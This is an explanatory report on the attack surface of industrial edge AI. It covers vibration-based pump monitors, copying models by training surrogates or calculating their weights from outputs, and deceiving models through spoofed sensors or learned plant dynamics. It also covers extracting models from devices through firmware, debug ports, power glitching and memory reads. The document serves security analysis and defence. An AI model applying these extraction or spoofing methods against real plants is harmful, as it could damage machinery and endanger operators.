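# Edge AI and industrial sensor pipelines as attack surfaces: copying a model and deceiving it through its sensors

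## What is an industrial edge AI pipeline, and where can an attacker reach it?

Edge AI means running a trained model on a device near the sensor that feeds it, instead of in a data centre. In industry, the device may be a battery-powered sensor bolted to a machine, a small computer in a cabinet, or a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that reads sensors and drives motors and valves in a fixed cycle. These devices are part of a plant's operational technology (OT), the computers, networks and other devices that monitor and control physical processes. The models on them check machinery for wear, inspect products, and raise an alarm when a process departs from its usual behaviour.

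A model on an industrial edge device is more exposed than one in a data centre. Its inputs come from the physical world, where a person near the machine may be able to disturb them, and the model sits in a box that a thief can unbolt. The security concern is that an attacker could copy the model, rebuild the device as a test bench, search on the bench for inputs that produce wrong answers, and present those inputs to the real system. Each step requires access to some part of the sensor pipeline, which runs from a physical quantity through the sensor, digitisation and preprocessing to the model and the action based on its output.

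### From the pump to the maintenance decision

A vibration monitor on a pump is an example of the whole pipeline. *Spiking Neural Networks for Low-Power Vibration-Based Predictive Maintenance* (Vasilache, Nitzsche et al., 2025) describes a model for detecting two faults in a progressing cavity pump, which moves thick liquids with a screw turning inside a rubber sleeve. The faults are overpressure, a discharge pressure above the pump's design maximum of 12 bar, and cavitation, in which vapour bubbles form and collapse in the liquid because the pressure on the suction side is too low.

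Faults like these, or a worn bearing, change how the housing vibrates, but often too subtly for a person to see in the signal. *In-Situ Fault Detection of Submerged Pump Impellers Using Encapsulated Accelerometers* (2025) gives this as the reason for using machine learning on pumps.

The accelerometer on the pump's hub measures vibration along three axes and digitises each of them 6,664 times a second. Frequencies above half that rate, 3,332 hertz, cannot appear correctly in the data that later stages receive. Every sensor also has a maximum reading, and it records any stronger vibration as that maximum. Mhapsekar, O'Shea and colleagues (2026), in *On Utilization of Edge-AI for condition monitoring towards predictive maintenance*, monitored a rotary valve in a dairy pilot plant and found that peak acceleration hit the sensor's limit of about 4 g in 2.3 to 7.3 percent of records, depending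 on the axis.

Software then cuts the stream into windows, which for the pump hold 16,384 readings per axis, or about 2.5 seconds. Feature calculation follows: it condenses each window into quantities that the model can use. The dairy monitor does this in the conventional way. Its sensor node takes frames of $N = 1{,}024$ samples, tapers the ends of each frame, and applies a fast Fourier transform, which splits the signal into its component frequencies. With a sampling rate $f_s$ of about 3,422 hertz, the spacing between neighbouring frequencies is

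$$\Delta f = \frac{f_s}{N} \approx 3.34\ \text{Hz}.$$

The node also calculates the root mean square (RMS) of the vibration, a measure of its overall strength. A 0.3-second frame is too short for the spectrum to resolve the valve's slow rotation, which is below or close to 3.34 hertz, as Mhapsekar and colleagues acknowledge. A model cannot react to a change that its features don't capture, whether a fault or an attacker caused it.

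The pump model's input is closer to the raw signal. The preprocessing software rescales each window by that window's own mean and standard deviation, encodes the remaining shape as a series of pulses, and passes the mean and standard deviation to the model separately. If the vibration halves in strength but keeps its shape, only the mean and standard deviation change on each axis. An attacker trying to copy the model needs the preprocessing steps and their constants as well as the network, because the network gives meaningless answers to data in any other form.

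The network is small, with about 80,000 weights. Vasilache and colleagues removed the weights nearest zero (pruning) and stored the rest at lower numerical precision (quantisation). The compressed network takes up 175 kilobytes, less space than two of the raw windows it classifies. For each window, it gives probabilities for normal running, overpressure and cavitation, and estimates flow, pressure and pump speed.

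On 607 test recordings, the model missed no case of overpressure or cavitation, and it wrongly flagged overpressure in 3.9 percent of the recordings that had none. These results are good, but the experiment had limitations. The operator held the pump at each setting for five minutes, so some test recordings may closely resemble training recordings. The researchers estimated the model's energy use on various chips but did not run it on the sensor. They also did not test the model against attempts to deceive it.

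At the end of the path, an alarm threshold turns the model's output into a warning, and a person or a planning system decides what to do about the machine. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, describes a fictional monitor that should give 30 days' notice of a generator failure, and names premature replacement as the risk. The opposite error, a missed fault, leaves the machine running until it breaks. At the dairy plant, staff used to replace the valve every year whatever its condition. Relying on a model's output instead of a fixed schedule avoids replacing good valves, but it also means that a wrong output can lead to damage.

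### Why the model sits beside the machine

The pump example shows a practical reason to run the model on the sensor. A single sensor recording three axes at two bytes a reading produces about 40 kilobytes a second, or 3.5 gigabytes a day. The sensor in the experiment sent its recordings over Bluetooth, which left a 13-second gap after every 2.5 seconds of data, so the recordings cover only about 16 percent of the running time. A model on the sensor would need to send only six numbers per window. Vasilache and colleagues add that constant transmission drains the battery.

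Mhapsekar and colleagues kept their analysis inside the dairy plant for two other reasons, so that monitoring would not rely on a cloud connection and so that raw process data could stay on site. *Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry* (Chigullapally, Vittala and colleagues, 2026) points to industrial tasks in which a delay of milliseconds can defeat the purpose. The pump monitor hardly needs that speed because it should give weeks of warning, so the reasons for processing its data locally are bandwidth, battery life and privacy.

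Running AI on edge devices exposes it to physical access and weak security administration. Chigullapally and colleagues describe industrial sensors and gateways that ship with default passwords and few means of updating, and plants that postpone security patches because installing them means stopping production. Oesch, Weber and colleagues (2026) add in *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* that anyone holding an edge device can try to read the model out of its hardware, which a cloud service's customers cannot do.

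### Where models sit in a plant

Engineers commonly describe a plant's networks with the Purdue model, a hierarchy that runs from the instruments on the machines up to the company's office systems. CISA and its partners assign typical AI uses to each level. The last column of the table shows where the parts of a typical pump installation fit in this hierarchy.

| Purdue level | What it contains | AI uses in the guidance by CISA | Pump example |
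|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Source of data for training models or identifying significant deviations | Accelerometer, pump motor |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs and remote terminal units | Small pre-trained models for local anomaly detection, load balancing and keeping a known safe state | PLC that sets the pump's speed |
| 2: local supervision | Control systems and operator screens for one process or line | Early signs of equipment anomalies, with alerts to operators | Screen that shows the alarm |
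| 3: site-wide supervision | Production management systems and historians (databases of past readings) | Predictive maintenance from aggregated data; recommendations to operators | Vibration history, maintenance planning |
| 4 and 5: enterprise networks | Business systems | Workflow optimisation, analysis of combined OT and office data, often with language models | Ordering of spare parts |

A sensor with a model inside doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. The guidance puts predictive maintenance at level 3, where software analyses data from the whole site behind several layers of network protection. The pump model is small enough to do much of that work at level 0, on the outside of a machine. CISA also notes that some OT devices now come with built-in AI, which may need an internet connection. Replacing an instrument can therefore bring a model into the plant and open a new connection to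 the internet.

The number of plants that have taken this step is uncertain. The most reliable dated figure comes from the OECD's *AI in manufacturing*, which uses data from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. In 2024, 10.6 percent of EU manufacturers with ten or more employees used some form of AI, up from about 7 percent in 2021. Only 2.8 percent used it to optimise production, which includes predictive maintenance and quality control. These shares are probably higher now, since Eurostat's figure for firms in all sectors rose from 13.5 percent in 2024 to 20 percent in 2025, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025).

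A survey commissioned by the network equipment maker Cisco found a far higher share, with 61 percent of industrial organisations running AI in live operations (RCR Wireless, 2026). Much of the gap may arise because Cisco's *2026 State of Industrial AI Report* (2026) covers companies with annual revenues above $100 million, while Eurostat counts firms with as few as ten employees. Neither figure measures edge AI separately.

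About 6 percent of manufacturers in the European data used off-the-shelf commercial AI, and fewer than 2 percent had developed their own. If many plants buy the same product, an attacker who wants to steal its model may be able to buy the product too.

### Four kinds of access to a sensor feed

"Access to the sensor feed" can mean reading the sensor's values, altering them, altering the physical quantity the sensor measures, or seeing the model's output. An attacker may have any one of these without the others.

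An attacker who can only read the sensor values gets the model's inputs but not its outputs. Someone who taps the link from the pump, or copies its vibration history from a historian, still learns how the machine normally runs and can use the recordings to train an independent model of normal behaviour. The recordings can also reveal the pump's flow and speed. The pump model estimated flow with an average error of 1.8 percent of the measured range, and speed with 1.4 percent, from the accelerometer alone, and an attacker with comparable training data could do the same. CISA warns that process measurements can reveal an organisation's activities, and that a model trained on them may preserve that information for longer than the plant would have kept the data.

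An attacker can alter the values after they are digitised, on the network, in a gateway or in the preprocessing software. The false data can be anything that fits the data format and passes any plausibility check, including a recording of the same pump from a healthy week. Running the model inside the sensor housing removes part of this opportunity, because raw readings never cross a network. The attacker then has to break into the device or falsify the result after it leaves. The dairy monitor passes data from a sensor node to a separate computer, so an attacker could still alter the data on that link.

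An attacker can alter the physical quantity a sensor measures without a password or network access. The attacker can shake the pump, change its load, or use out-of-band signal injection, which alters a sensor's reading with a physical signal the sensor was not built to measure. Encryption does not prevent this, because the device encrypts the altered reading like any other. However, the attacker loses precision, because the disturbance mixes with the pump's real vibration and must pass through the mounting, the sensor's range, the sampling and the rescaling before it reaches the model.

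An attacker who can see the model's output may see anything from full probabilities to a lamp on a panel. The output alone reveals when the model detects a problem with the pump. An attacker who also sees the sensor readings can pair each input with its output and use the pairs to train a copy of the model. If the attacker can alter the readings, they can also choose the inputs. The machine's pace limits how many pairs they can collect. At one recording about every 15 seconds, the experimental pump setup would give about 5,600 a day, and even an uninterrupted series of 2.5-second windows would give only about 35,000.

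### Copying, deceiving and degrees of knowledge

Model extraction means obtaining a model's weights, its architecture or a working imitation without permission. The imitation is a surrogate model. Its fidelity is the share of test inputs on which it gives the same output as the deployed model. For a deployed model $f$, a surrogate $g$ and test inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$,

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[g(x_i) = f(x_i)\right],$$

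where the bracketed term counts 1 when the two outputs agree and 0 when they differ. Fidelity differs from accuracy, since a faithful copy repeats the original's mistakes.

In an experiment that was not an attack, Mhapsekar and colleagues labelled a vibration record as anomalous when its combined RMS strength was 0.5 millimetres per second or less, and trained models on 1,029 records labelled this way. One model then agreed with the rule on 257 of 258 test records, and another agreed on all of them. A single threshold is about the easiest rule to copy, and a high score can mislead even when the target is harder. If 99 percent of a pump's recordings are normal, a surrogate that always answers "normal" may reach a fidelity of about 99 percent even though it contains no useful information about faults.

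Evasion means changing an input at run time so that the model gives a wrong output that serves the attacker. For the pump, this could be a "normal" result during cavitation, which hides damage, or a false overpressure alarm, which may stop a healthy machine. Transfer means that an evasive input designed on one model also works against another. An attacker who practises on a surrogate relies on this. Oesch and colleagues consider transfer likely between models built for the same task, even when their architectures differ, but how far this holds for a particular pump and sensor needs to be tested.

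Security researchers also classify attackers by what they know. A white-box attacker knows the whole model, a grey-box attacker knows part of it (perhaps the architecture and preprocessing from a product manual, but not the weights), and a black-box attacker knows the model only through its outputs. Knowledge and access vary independently. A former employee of the vendor may have all the weights but no way to reach the pump, and a cleaner who stands next to the pump every night may know nothing about the model.

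### Four attacker profiles

To describe access to the device itself, Oesch and colleagues define four profiles, ordered roughly by the access they require:

- A1, input and query access: the attacker can choose inputs, such as physical stimuli to the sensor, and observe the outputs that the device exposes by design.
- A2, software control: the attacker controls an application, the operating system or a driver, but not the protected part of the processor, if there is one.
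- A3, device capture: the attacker holds a device and can read its storage, use its debugging connections, measure its power use or electromagnetic emissions for side channels (unintended leakage that depends on the computation), and attempt limited fault injection, which means disturbing the hardware so that it makes errors.
- A4, laboratory access: the attacker can also open the chip's packaging and probe its circuits.

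Oesch and colleagues warn that these profiles are not a strict hierarchy. An A2 attacker can trigger some hardware faults from software without touching the device, while an A3 attacker with the device on a bench does not automatically control the code in its protected area. A defence against A3 attackers may therefore leave a gap that an A2 attacker can use.

They also ask that any security claim include the attack budget it assumes, meaning the number of queries or side-channel measurements, the time and equipment, and the number of captured devices. A claim that the pump monitor "resists extraction" means little if readers don't know whether the attacker had one unit for an afternoon or twenty units for a year.

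An A1 attacker can both influence the sensor's input and see the model's output, but in a plant a person may have only one of these abilities. Someone who can shake the pump but cannot see the alarm screen has only the first, and someone who can only read the vibration data has neither. The profiles also describe an attacker's position towards one device, while copying a model in order to deceive it can involve two. The same person may be an A3 attacker towards a monitor bought second-hand and, at best, an A1 attacker towards the identical monitor on the pump.

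## Can a model be copied by watching its inputs and outputs?

An attacker can imitate a model without seeing its weights by recording its inputs and outputs and training a surrogate on them. A few hundred examples may be enough to imitate a simple model, but they must include the outputs the attacker cares about, such as alarms. Tapping a sensor line is not enough, because it captures none of the model's outputs.

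### Training a surrogate on a model's answers

For the pump monitor, one example would be a 2.5-second window of vibration $x_i$ and the model's answer $f(x_i)$: normal, overpressure or cavitation. The attacker picks a model $g$ with adjustable weights $\theta$ and looks for the weights that minimise the total disagreement over $n$ examples,

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(g_\theta(x_i),\, f(x_i)\big),$$

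where the loss $\ell$ grows as the two outputs move apart. Ordinary training compares a model's output with the correct answer. Here the deployed model's answer takes its place, mistakes included. The attacker then runs the surrogate on examples held back from training and calculates its fidelity, the share on which it agrees with the deployed model.

The number of examples needed to copy a model depends on the model. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026), a paper on privacy in machine learning, estimates that hundreds of queries (inputs the attacker submits to see the model's answers) may be enough for a simple, smooth function of a few variables, while complex functions generally need many more. Attackers who can choose their inputs need fewer queries if they pick those on which the current surrogate is least certain. *Extracting Cloud-based Model with Prior Knowledge* (2023)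 therefore defines a successful extraction as one that reaches a set fidelity within a maximum number of queries.

Attackers can also aim for different kinds of copy. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) treats task accuracy as the easiest goal. The copy should give correct answers, whether or not the original does. Fidelity is harder because the copy must also reproduce the original's mistakes, such as the pump model's false overpressure alarms.

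Functional equivalence is harder still because it requires the same output for every input. Even a functionally equivalent copy may have different weights from the original. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), neurons that output their weighted input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling a ReLU's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's behaviour unchanged, so querying cannot reveal which version the device holds.

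An attacker who wants to deceive the model needs a copy with high fidelity, meaning close agreement with the model, more than one with high accuracy. Jagielski and colleagues point out that more of the deceptive inputs developed on a faithful copy also work on the original. The copy has to agree with the model near the border between two answers, because deceptive inputs are disturbed readings close to that border. A copy that matches the model on a week of ordinary vibration may still draw the border in the wrong place.

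Surrogates trained this way tend not to match the original model perfectly. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (Foerster, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which the attacker had all the original training data and training settings, yet the best copy reached only 93.4 percent fidelity.

### What a sensor feed leaves out

To copy a classifier, an attacker who has tapped a sensor line must get the model's outputs from somewhere else, such as an alarm lamp, an operator's screen, or a motor that slows in response. All of these are imperfect labels. Alarm software may wait for several positive windows in a row before it lights the lamp, and a motor may slow for reasons unrelated to the model. The attacker also has to match each label to the right window of data.

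Suppose an attacker overcomes all this and records one decision every 10 seconds, or 8,640 input-output pairs a day. If 0.1 percent of the decisions are alarms, the attacker records about nine alarms a day, and a single disturbance lasting 90 seconds could produce all nine. Collecting 500 alarms at this rate would take about 58 days.

A surrogate that always answers "normal" would reach a fidelity of 99.9 percent on these pairs. The remedy is to calculate fidelity separately for each answer $c$ that the deployed model gives:

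$$\text{fidelity}_c = \frac{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[f(x_i)=c \text{ and } g(x_i)=c]}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[f(x_i)=c]}.$$

If alarms make up a share $p$ of the decisions, the overall figure is a weighted average,

$$\text{fidelity} = (1-p)\,\text{fidelity}_{\text{normal}} + p\,\text{fidelity}_{\text{alarm}}.$$

With $p = 0.001$, a surrogate that always answers "normal" scores 100 percent on normal decisions and 0 percent on alarms. Anyone claiming a successful extraction should report both scores, because a surrogate that always answers "alarm" would have the opposite ones. They should also report how many alarms the alarm score is based on. With only nine alarms, each disagreement lowers alarm fidelity by 11 percentage points.

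A passive observer has to wait for faults, but an attacker who can influence the machine could cause them, for example by restricting the flow into the pump until it cavitates. The attacker could then repeat the test at slightly different settings to find where the model's output changes. However, every successful test sets off the alarm, so *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (2019) assumes that an attacker cannot query a plant's detector, even as a black box. An attacker with a second unit on a bench avoids this restriction, because no operator hears the alarm there.

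Labels matter less when the target is an anomaly detector, a model that learns normal process behaviour and raises an alarm when readings depart from it. The manufacturer or plant trains the detector mostly on normal readings. An eavesdropper can record these too, and they can be enough to build a surrogate. But the eavesdropper doesn't know the original's alarm threshold and, without seeing any of its outputs, can't measure how closely the surrogate matches it.

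### Calculating the weights from the outputs

Cryptographers have developed a more exact method, which calculates a network's weights instead of training an imitation. It exploits the shape of ReLU networks. With one hidden layer, the output is

$$f(x) = \sum_j v_j \max(0,\; w_j \cdot x + b_j) + c,$$

where $w_j$ and $b_j$ are the incoming weights and bias of neuron $j$, $v_j$ is its outgoing weight and $c$ is a constant. As long as no neuron switches on or off, the output changes along a straight slope. When neuron $j$ switches, the slope jumps by exactly $\pm v_j w_j$.

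The attacker moves along a line through the space of possible inputs, finds the kinks by repeatedly halving the search interval, and measures the slope on either side of each kink. The difference between the two slopes gives one neuron's weights, up to an unknown positive or negative factor. After working out the signs and biases, the attacker treats the first layer as known and repeats the process on the next.

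With this approach, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov recovered a digit-recognition network of 100,000 weights in 2020, using about 3 million queries and less than an hour of computation. The approach proved hard to extend to deeper networks. In *Navigating the Deep*, Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) explain that researchers who later reported success on deep networks had assumed that part of the recovery was already complete, and that the real attack stalled after the third layer. Liu and colleagues fixed several causes of failure and extracted networks with eight hidden layers of eight neurons each. The copy's output was within 0.036 percent of the original's on 73 percent of the input space.

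These attacks use the network's raw output, read to many decimal places. A monitor with an alarm lamp reveals only a label, which researchers long regarded as a defence, as Chen, Dong and colleagues recount in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024). An attacker who sees only labels can still find the boundary where the label changes, even without seeing the slope of the output. That boundary bends wherever a neuron switches on or off, so the attacker can trace it and calculate weights from the bends.

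In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024), Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues used this idea to extract nearly a million parameters. However, Ito, Miura and Todo note in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) that the earlier team looked inside the model for one step when testing on trained networks. They then carried out the whole attack on trained networks using only the models' output labels.

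The target models classified images of digits or clothing, and each had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons and roughly 14,000 parameters. The attack recovered every neuron except those that were never or almost never active. On 100,000 inputs of random noise, the copies gave the same label as the originals 98.5 to 100 percent of the time. This figure does not directly measure agreement on ordinary images.

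The attack took about 5 billion queries for the networks with four hidden layers and 106 billion for those with six. At one decision every 10 seconds, 5 billion queries would take about 1,700 years. On a captured device that answered 1,000 queries a second, they would take about two months.

Speed is only one obstacle. Ito and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the architecture and can submit any combination of numbers as an input, and that the model is a fully connected ReLU network running at high numerical precision. The pump monitor meets few of these conditions. One window contains 49,152 readings, and nobody can set each one independently by shaking the pump. The monitor also encodes vibration as pulses, and its compressed weights have low precision.

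Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) showed in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* that a single neuron that is almost always active can block the attack, and that observing it switch off becomes exponentially harder in deeper networks. They got around some of these cases by recovering the missing weights from later layers.

Researchers are also working to remove the other assumptions. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) addresses the case where the attacker does not know the architecture of a convolutional network, a type common in image and signal processing. For now, an attacker who can only watch a working plant can gain much more by training a surrogate than by calculating weights.

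### Models split between the edge and the cloud

Some systems run the first layers of a network on the edge device and the rest in a data centre. This arrangement, called split inference, spares a small device most of the computation but sends the network's intermediate results, or features, across a link. Someone who intercepts these features learns how the model represents its input as well as its output.

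Rossolini, Brau and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting edge features for transferable adversarial attacks in distributed machine learning*, measured how much this helps. The attacker submits images to a split classifier and captures the features each one produces, without knowing the architecture, the weights or where the network was split. The features arrive as one long list of numbers, but neighbouring points in an image tend to vary together, so the attacker can recover the original grid from correlations within the list. With 512 captured lists, the method found the grid's correct width in every case tested.

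The researchers then trained a surrogate on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. They trained its first part to reproduce the captured features and the whole surrogate to give the right output. They judged the surrogate mainly by how well it helped to deceive the original model, rather than by how closely it matched that model.

In the simplest test, they designed small disturbances using only the surrogate, then presented the altered images to the target. The success rate was 96 percent when the surrogate had learned from features and 61 percent when it had not. The next table shows success rates against one target, ResNet56, for a different attack that could also query the target up to 100 times per image while refining the disturbance.

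| Labels or scores used to train the surrogate | Without features | With features |
|---|---|---|
| True labels, no outputs from the target | 67.4% | 95.7% |
| The target's labels | 66.3% | 93.5% |
| The target's full scores | 69.6% | 96.7% |

Learning from the target's features improved the attack by 27 to 28 percentage points. The target's outputs hardly mattered, since an attacker with correctly labelled data for the same task did about as well without them. But learning from features could make the attack worse when the target was split late in the network and the surrogate early. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, features captured after the first block of one target did not help, though features from later blocks did.

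Access to the part of the model that runs on the device can also be enough to deceive the whole model. In *Edge-Only Universal Adversarial Attacks in Distributed Learning*, Rossolini, Baldi and colleagues used only the edge layers to design disturbances that misled the cloud layers, which the attacker had never seen.

In both studies, the attacker has more than access to the link. The 2025 experiment requires the input that produced each set of features, and Rossolini and colleagues assume that the attacker has got past any encryption. They suggest that this could happen through a leak from the device's protected hardware, or that the attacker could be a paying customer of a shared service who receives the features legitimately. A plant that buys split inference from a vendor might share its model with such customers. The pump monitor runs its whole network on the sensor, so it sends no features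 that an attacker could intercept.

### Learning the behaviour of the plant

An attacker who can read sensor values and control commands may not need to copy the AI model to deceive the controller. Control engineers have studied an attacker who learns how the plant responds to commands, then sends the controller believable false readings. The attacker doesn't need separate labels to learn this, because each new reading shows the result of the previous command.

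Khojasteh, Khina and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-based Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems*, analyse the simplest case, a plant with a single state $X_k$ at time $k$, such as a temperature or a level. It changes according to

$$X_{k+1} = aX_k + U_k + W_k,$$

where $U_k$ is the controller's command, $W_k$ is random disturbance with variance $\sigma^2$, and $a$ determines how strongly the present state carries over to the next. The controller knows $a$ and the attacker does not. At first the attacker only listens, and estimates $a$ from the recorded states and commands. Least squares, the usual way to fit a line to data, gives

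$$\hat a = \frac{\sum_k X_k\,(X_{k+1}-U_k)}{\sum_k X_k^2}.$$

The attacker then takes over both signals, sending harmful commands to the plant and invented readings $V_k$ to the controller. These readings follow the same equation with $\hat a$ in place of $a$.

To check for deception, the controller subtracts the value it expects from the value it receives. In normal operation the difference, or residual, is just the random disturbance. During the attack it is

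$$V_{k+1} - aV_k - U_k = \tilde W_k + (\hat a - a)V_k,$$

where $\tilde W_k$ is artificial noise that imitates the real disturbance. A perfect estimate removes the last term and leaves nothing to detect. An estimate that is off by 0.1, with false readings whose average square is $4\sigma^2$, raises the variance of the residual by 4 percent. The controller needs many readings to distinguish so small an increase from chance.

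Replaying an old recording is a cruder method. The controller can detect it by adding small random changes to its commands, because the recording doesn't respond to them. The learned model does respond, so Khojasteh and colleagues propose that the controller instead add a signal that makes the plant's behaviour harder to learn.

In *Learning-based attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Rangi, Khojasteh and Franceschetti (2020) proved for linear plants that, when the controller needs high confidence to decide whether it is under attack, the time an attacker must spend listening grows in proportion to how long they want to stay hidden. A data historian with months of readings and commands could give the attacker that much data at once.

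The analysis makes the strong assumption that the attacker fully controls both signals. It also assumes that the defender knows the plant perfectly, which real operators do not. Real pumps and valves also wear, stick and respond nonlinearly, so both sides would make larger errors in practice than in the analysis.

### How much of the evidence is industrial?

Most of the evidence on copying neural networks comes from image classifiers. Liu, Ito, Rossolini and their colleagues worked with images of digits, clothing and house numbers, and with small photographs. Khojasteh, Rangi and their colleagues studied industrial control, but by mathematically analysing idealised plants. None of these groups copied a vibration monitor, a fault classifier or a model on a PLC. The nearest industrial result is the dairy experiment, which was not an attack. In it, models learned to reproduce a simple threshold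 rule from about a thousand records.

Industrial models could be easier to copy than image classifiers because many have two or three possible answers and use a handful of features from a machine that behaves in much the same way every day. But rare alarms, unknown preprocessing and the slow pace of decisions make copying harder. Success rates for copying image classifiers are therefore a poor guide to how many examples an attacker would need to copy a particular pump's model.

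### Coarser outputs, rate limits and encrypted links

A designer can make a model's weights harder to calculate by rounding its scores or showing only a label. The label-only attack by Ito and colleagues used about 1,800 times as many queries as the 2020 attack on raw outputs, even though its target network had about a seventh as many parameters. The two networks also differed in depth, so the comparison is inexact.

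Light rounding of a model's outputs can stop one copying attack but not another. In a student project at MIT, *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*, Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja rounded the outputs of very small networks in steps of about half a billionth. The original attack failed in all nine trials. The students then designed an attack that makes larger changes to the input and counts how many rounding levels the output crosses. It succeeded in all six trials with rounding steps up to about two millionths, and in none with steps of about one ten-thousandth or more. They counted a copy as useful if its average error was below 50 percent, which is a lenient standard. A preliminary test on a network with two hidden layers produced a useful copy even with rounding steps of 0.008.

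The same students found that rounding the weights to 16 bits barely affected the original attack, while rounding to 8 bits stopped it. Many edge models already use 8-bit weights to save memory, so they may have some accidental protection against this attack. Kurian and Aysu proposed training a network so that its weights are harder to calculate, as the first defence designed against such attacks. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) describes an attack on this defence.

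Coarse outputs protect much less against an attacker who trains a surrogate, because the training doesn't require scores with many decimal places. In Rossolini and colleagues' experiment, replacing full scores with labels reduced the attacker's success by only about three percentage points. A plant also can't withhold the label, because operators need the alarm.

Rate limits work best against attacks that need very many queries. The 5,000 examples in the split-inference experiment would take only 14 hours to collect at one decision every 10 seconds, and a limit doesn't stop an observer who records the decisions the plant makes anyway. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists query monitoring, altered outputs and restricted access among the measures cloud providers can use. A cloud provider can monitor a customer's account and close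 it, but the vendor of a stand-alone sensor can't do the same to a unit on someone's bench. An attacker with twenty identical units can also collect answers twenty times as fast.

Encrypting the links keeps an eavesdropper from reading sensor values, features and results in transit, provided that the keys and both ends of the link stay secure. It is the most direct defence against the interception that Rossolini and colleagues describe. However, an observer can still see an alarm lamp light up or a motor stop. The timing of encrypted messages can also reveal the label if a battery-powered sensor transmits only when it detects a fault. Sending messages of equal length at regular intervals prevents this leak but uses more battery power.

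## How can a model be read out of a device, and what stops it?

An attacker who holds an edge device may be able to copy its model directly instead of training a surrogate. The easiest way is to copy an unprotected file from the device's storage. If the manufacturer has encrypted the file, the attacker can look for the key, or for the decrypted model in the device's memory. The hardest way is to calculate the weights from the chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions. Researchers have recovered thousands of weights this way, but Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) write in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* that they know of no attack that has recovered every layer of a realistic trained model from an edge device.

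### Copying the model file

The pump monitor's compressed network is 175 kilobytes, so an attacker who can read the monitor's storage could copy it in seconds. Most of the evidence on how often developers leave such files unprotected comes from phone apps. Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, collected about 210,000 Android apps and found 16,500 models in them. They could read 48.8 percent of the models without breaking any protection. Many apps contained the same model, and 33.8 percent of the roughly 3,000 unique models were unprotected. The share of unprotected models rose between 2020 and 2023.

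Anyone can download and unpack an Android app, while reading an industrial monitor's software may require opening its case. The phone figures are therefore a poor guide to how many industrial models an attacker could copy this way, but they suggest that many developers skip even basic protection.

Some tools can use a model without breaking its encryption. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a program called DeMistify that finds the model in a phone app, along with the code needed to run it, and writes scripts to operate both. It reused models from 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps (82.7 percent). An attacker with this control can query the model as fast as the hardware allows and train a surrogate on the answers.

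An attacker who copies a model file may still have to find out what preprocessing the model expects and what its outputs mean. Many models on phones also come in TensorFlow Lite, a compact format that runs a model but cannot calculate how small changes to the input would affect the output. Attackers use that calculation to design deceptive inputs. The tool REOM converted 92.6 percent of 244 such models into a format that supports this calculation. Tsiatsikas and colleagues report that white-box attacks then succeeded 89 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for black-box attacks.

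Encrypting the model file adds little delay. Nayan and colleagues decrypted a one-megabyte model in 0.02 seconds on a Pixel 6 phone, and a device only has to do this when it loads the model. Storing the key safely is harder. Nayan and colleagues cite earlier research that found keys in the same app packages as the models they protected. Industrial sensors have a similar problem because they must restart after a power cut with nobody there to type in a key.

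One solution is to keep the key on a server and release it only after remote attestation, in which the device sends signed evidence that it is running approved software. A trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated part of a processor that other software cannot read or modify, can produce this evidence and hold the key. Oesch and colleagues consider this the most useful role for a TEE in edge AI. The device must reach the server when it requests the key, so a plant that isolates its control network would need a server on site.

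### Firmware and debug connections

Small devices often store the model in their firmware, the permanent software on their chips. An attacker can try to read the model through a debug connection, which engineers use to program and inspect the device during development. Manufacturers can disable the connection and block reads of the chip's memory. They can also add authenticated boot, which checks a digital signature before the device runs any software. This stops an attacker from installing firmware that copies out the model.

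An attacker with physical access to the device may get around these protections by fault injection. Briefly disturbing the power supply can make a processor skip an instruction, such as the one that blocks reading. Oesch and colleagues list this "power glitching" as a way to extract firmware.

Some edge devices run their models on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits the designer configures after manufacture. Encrypting the configuration file hides the circuit design, but weights loaded from separate memory need their own encryption. In 2020, researchers broke the configuration encryption of two families of Xilinx FPGAs in an attack called Starbleed, which required access only to the configuration interface.

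FPGAs can also include sensors that detect tampering and erase the keys. Oesch and colleagues warn that an attacker could trigger this response to shut a device down. Erasing the keys in the pump's monitor would protect the model but leave the pump running without a fault alarm.

### Reading the model while it runs

Encryption protects a stored model, but a processor normally can't use the weights until they are decrypted. An attacker who controls the device's software, perhaps through a default password, can search its memory for the decrypted model. Nayan and colleagues describe an earlier tool that recovered models this way despite three layers of encryption.

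The tool recovered no complete, usable models when the researchers tried it on ten encrypted ones from their own collection. Some apps blocked the tool, and others ran their models only after the user registered with a local phone number or bank account. An attacker would not need to register to trigger the model on an industrial monitor that runs it all day. But the tool relies on recognising common model formats, and a custom industrial device may use a different one.

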